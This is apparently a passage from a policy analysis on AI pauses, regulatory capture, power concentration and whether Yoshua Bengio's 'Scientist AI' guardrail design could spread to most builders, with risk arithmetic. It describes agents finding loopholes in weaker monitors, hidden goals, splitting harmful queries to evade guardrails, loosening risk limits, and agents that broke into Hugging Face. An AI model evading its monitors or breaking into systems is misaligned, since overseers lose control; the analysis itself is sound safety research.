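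At the start of these ten months, the leading labs said that none of them could pause alone. By the end, one had adopted small delays on its own, but none had accepted a binding joint limit on speed. The November plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

### The objection that China won't pause

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, Axios reports. Leavy (2026) objects similarly in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. According to Parekh, neither the US nor the Chinese government took up Amodei's call that month, so no one can cite a Chinese commitment in reply.

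The objection is much stronger against a long pause than a short delay. If Chinese labs are four to seven months behind, American labs could delay by a few months and still be ahead, as long as they can measure the gap reliably. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants to keep the chip controls while seeking an agreement with China, and he welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both sides recognise a danger that gives them a reason to slow down, though it falls far short of a joint limit on the pace of development.

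Another reply questions how much a Chinese lead would matter. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei gives too little support for his claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. A slightly better model might not bring military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, alliances and much else. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

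This is a good challenge to the idea that any Chinese lead would be decisive, but it doesn't show that a large lead would be harmless. A dangerous agent built in China could also harm people elsewhere even if it never gave China an advantage. A limit among American labs alone can delay dangerous agents, but it can last only if Chinese labs join it or lack the means to build such agents.

### The objection that a limit protects the leaders

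Critics also see proposals like Amodei's as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. The worry is reasonable, since a joint limit on speed would tend to preserve the labs' ranking from when it begins.

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry shouldn't police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The New York politician Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, says technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals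 for mandatory outside audits in several states.

Anthropic gives up at least something by delaying, so the delay is better evidence of sincerity than a letter. But investors may not have expected it to hurt the company. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have expected the rules to bind rivals, or thought a six-week delay too short to matter.

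A self-interested proposal can still reduce risk, and its terms determine whether it protects the leaders more than the public. A limit that applies only to frontier models would constrain the largest labs most and leave smaller ones free to catch up. Requiring expensive tests of every developer would burden smaller labs most and make it harder for them to catch up. Karpf's objection also supports having the government set and enforce the limit, instead of letting the companies supervise each other.

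### The danger of having only one or two builders

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, so having only a few builders does not guarantee safety.

Even if a small group of builders keeps its AI under control, its members might use their power dangerously. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio says a worldwide dictatorship built with AI is probably even more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he now sees a technical way to avoid the accident. A small group could use AI to watch its opponents, shape public opinion and develop weapons that other countries can't resist. Previous dictatorships lacked these tools, so Bengio expects such a regime to be much harder to remove.

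Bengio wants control over very strong AI to be distributed, instead of resting with one or two companies or governments. Distributing control would make a joint limit harder to keep, since two labs can cooperate more easily than ten. But two labs could also agree to use their AI against everyone else.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares the risks of different ways to govern AI. It rates a US government project to race for control of AI as low risk for misuse by malicious outsiders, because few people would have the technology, but high risk for loss of control of the AI, war and authoritarian rule. It rates an international halt as low risk for misuse, loss of control and war, and medium risk for authoritarian rule. These ratings are the authors' opinions and favour the policy the paper supports, but they show why the number of builders alone is a poor measure of safety.

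Bengio proposes a treaty among countries, perhaps only democracies at first. Its members would agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily. Under such a treaty, a few labs could still build the AI while many countries decided what those labs were allowed to build.

More members would make the treaty harder to negotiate but not necessarily harder to keep. In the 1 − 1/n condition, n is the number of parties that could profit by breaking the limit. A country that helps inspect the labs but has no lab of its own doesn't increase n, and it has a strong interest in catching cheaters.

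## Whether a safe design can spread to most builders

Under Bengio's proposed treaty, countries would promise to develop advanced AI safely, which assumes somebody has a safe method to offer them. A builder gives up less by adopting a safe design than by holding back, because it can keep selling a product. But the design doesn't constrain builders that don't use it.

### What partial adoption achieves

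Suppose a share q of N independent builders adopts a completely safe design. The other (1 − q)N builders still carry a risk of p each, so the total risk is

1 − (1 − p)^((1 − q)N).

With 50 builders and a p of 5%, that gives:

| Builders that adopt | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 92.3% |
| 1 | 91.9% |
| 25 | 72.3% |
| 45 | 22.6% |
| 48 | 9.8% |
| 49 | 5% |

If only the inventor uses the design, the total risk falls by 0.4 percentage points, the same as if the inventor had built nothing. The first 25 adopters together lower the risk by 20 points, and the next 20 lower it by another 50. Even a voluntary scheme that signed up nine builders in ten would leave almost a one-in-four chance of catastrophe. The real risk would probably be higher, because the builders that refuse are likely to be the reckless ones.

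A real design wouldn't be completely safe either. If it cut each builder's risk from 5% to 0.5% and all 50 adopted it, the total risk would be 22.2%, about the same as if 45 of them adopted a perfectly safe one.

### What adoption would cost a lab

In his April 2026 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Bengio said he didn't expect a Scientist AI to cost significantly more to train than an ordinary model. It would use the same kinds of neural network, the same methods of adjusting the weights and the same raw data, but it would learn to estimate whether statements are true instead of predicting the next word. Before training, software would label "The Earth is flat" as a claim somebody made, and label proofs and direct measurements as facts. To explain why people claim the Earth is flat, the system would have to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

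Bengio's design should be fairly easy to fit into existing training, but it would limit a lab's use of reinforcement learning. Labs now rely heavily on this method, which rewards a model for the results of its actions. The design rules out rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers, because Bengio thinks such rewards create hidden goals. A lab that switched might therefore end up with agents that are worse at long tasks.

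Bengio thinks the method might instead produce a more capable system, because the training concentrates on understanding what is true. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing more in the method if he were right. Bengio replied that the companies hadn't yet seen the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps them busy making small changes to their current methods. A leading lab that moved a fifth of its staff to a new method could fall behind its main rival if the method failed. Wiblin suggested that a lab already behind has more reason to take that risk, which Bengio found plausible. The first adopter might then be a weak lab, and stronger ones would probably follow only if its models sold well.

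A lab could also keep its current agents and add a Scientist AI as a guardrail. Bengio accepts that this would roughly double the computing power needed if the guardrail had to be as capable as the agent, but he says a guardrail needs less because predicting harm is a more specialised job. He warns in the same interview, however, that an agent can find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself, so a guardrail that uses less computing power may not be good enough for the most capable agents.

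The guardrail would also add to running costs. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an explainer from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop the design, describes three estimates for each question: the answer, the chance of harm if the system releases it, and the chance of harm if it doesn't. The system withholds the answer if releasing it adds too much risk. Bengio expects the system to reject many requests when it is unsure what counts as harm. Customers complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, and they might like a more cautious system even less.

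### Turning the predictor into an agent

Most commercial demand is for agents, and a pure predictor can't meet it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he should have communicated this part of his plan better, and described an extension he had been working on more recently. The system would estimate the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, and would use those estimates to choose what to do.

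If a company trains an agent separately from its guardrail, the agent could learn which actions the guardrail rejects and find harmful ones that it mistakenly allows. Bengio considers a fully adversarial contest between the two hopeless because no guardrail is perfect. He proposes using one neural network for both the agent and the guardrail and training them together. The guardrail would estimate how reliable its own answers are, and training would keep the agent away from actions where the guardrail is uncertain.

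Bengio said the same mathematics would give this agent a guarantee similar to the predictor's. A guardrail added to someone else's agent is the easiest version to adopt, but it gives weaker protection because the two weren't trained together.

### What the theory proves

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, summer 2026) presents the mathematics for the predictor. It derives an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, defined as one whose use, even behind its guardrail, would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount.

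Their argument starts by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, which measures how far their probabilities are from those an ideal reasoner would reach with the same data. Some fraction of the predictors in each band is dangerous. Let R be the largest such fraction in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random. Let C be the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. At every step of training,

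probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that C and R are small is hard.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Scientist AI checks a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users, and harming each user would take 100 wrong safety judgements. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors. The theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because a single hidden goal could cause all the errors together.

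Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would either appear in the explanations the system gives for its predictions or cause a pattern of errors that training penalises. They concede that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so training would steer it towards dangerous answers only by accident.

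Nobody can directly calculate either number in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. The safety case also depends on the ideal reasoner being safe behind the guardrail, and it may not be if the data contain too little information about a hazard or if somebody has rigged them. The paper sets out what the data-labeling software must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

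The result does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents built around the predictor. It also covers only a single predictor. If 50 builders adopted the design, their systems would interact, and Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of those interactions to future work.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of predictions, but labs also care about cost, speed and success on long tasks, which the theorem doesn't cover. The announcement describes agentic extensions as current research. The paper is a good reason to build and test a small Scientist AI, but it is probably not enough to make a leading lab abandon a method that already earns billions.

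### Too late and too expensive

According to Wiblin's summary, critics of the plan say frontier AI is advancing so fast, and is so expensive to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. LawZero launched with US$30 million and later reported having raised more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. But a frontier-scale Scientist AI would need billions.

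LawZero's finances have since improved a great deal. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to it (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing capacity in Canada (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). But the full amount is a little over US$200 million, about what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in two days. It might not cover even one frontier training run, let alone the experiments before it.

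LawZero could wait for training to get cheaper. If a frontier-scale predictor cost $2 billion to train today and LawZero had $200 million to spend, it would have to wait one year with costs falling tenfold a year, or about two years with costs falling threefold a year. By then, the agents the predictor had to check would be one or two years more advanced than those it was designed to match.

Bengio doesn't expect LawZero to build the full version alone. He wants to show, with small models or by fine-tuning existing ones, that the method makes a system more honest without making it less capable. Companies, governments or philanthropists could then pay for a large version. An established lab already has the chips and staff, so the shortage of money hinders LawZero more than it hinders adoption of the design.

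The objection about time is harder to answer. In April, Bengio thought the engineering needed to speed up over the coming year or two. He plans to release rough versions early, though the mathematical guarantees probably won't apply to them. He hopes an early guardrail will reduce the risk enough to gain time to build the agent. Wiblin adds that even a less intelligent guardrail could be useful as an independent judge, given that Anthropic had been using its Mythos model to monitor itself. That is a fair argument for adding one, but a capable enough agent could still outwit it.

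### Making the design compulsory

If labs won't adopt a safe design voluntarily, governments could require it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues discuss such a rule for a different property in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Their "law-following" agents would refuse illegal orders and wouldn't use illegal means to carry out legal ones, and the accompanying policy proposal would require this by law.

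Bengio thinks governments avoid regulating AI partly because they fear giving other countries an advantage. A safe and competitive method would weaken that fear. He would still want regulation, because some companies would build dangerous AI even with a safe alternative available.

Such a law would be hard to enforce from outside a lab. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell from a system's answers whether its training ignored the consequences of those answers. An inspector would probably need to see the training code, the data, and how the lab chose which version of the model to keep. Such inspections are practical for a few large trainers but not for thousands of operators.

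### Three routes to other builders

The design could reach other builders in three main ways:

| Route | Who can decline | Who can remove the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers build it into their models | Each trainer | The trainer, and any operator who has the weights |
| Operators add it as a guardrail | Each operator | Each operator |
| LawZero publishes it for everyone | Every builder | Anyone running their own copy |

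If the companies that train models built in the safe design, operators would get the protection without having to choose it. Because so many operators rent models from a few providers, those providers' decisions could cover thousands of agents. But if even one provider declined, dangerous customers could avoid the protection by renting from it.

A customer can't switch off a guardrail that runs on the provider's computers, but might get round it by splitting a harmful job into questions that each look safe. Bengio and colleagues note that many acceptable answers could add up to a larger danger, and suggest giving the whole series a limited risk budget. That wouldn't work if the customer spread the questions among several providers. And if a trainer published the weights, operators could run the model without any guardrail.

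Operators can use the predictor as a guardrail on an agent. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and separate software allows the installation only if the forecast meets preset safety limits. A company worried about its agent damaging its systems has a good reason to pay for this.

An operator who wants to do harm can refuse to install the guardrail, or install it and loosen it. In LawZero's explainer, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm, so the system withholds the answer. But the system's designers choose which harms count and how much risk to allow. Anyone who controls the software could raise the risk limit above 30% and get the answer.

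Spreading a safe design to most operators is also unreliable when there are many of them. If 10,000 operators each posed a 0.1% risk and 90% of them used a perfect guardrail, the remaining 1,000 would still create a total risk of 63%. If 99% used it, the total risk would be 9.5%.

**LawZero publishes the design.** It has already published the theory, so trainers anywhere can try the method without LawZero's permission. Publishing only the method mostly helps trainers, because few other builders can afford to train a capable predictor. Publishing a trained model's weights would help operators too, but they could then turn a strong predictor into an agent without its guardrail. If the method makes AI more capable, as Bengio hopes, careless builders would also benefit. If nearly everyone used the same design, a flaw in it could make all their systems fail together.

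Bengio acknowledges that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could "just remove the guardrail" or tell the system to fend for itself, and that this would be as dangerous as an accidental loss of control. Making the design cheaper or more capable wouldn't change that person's mind. To stop them, others would have to deny them the weights, the chips or access to a capable model.
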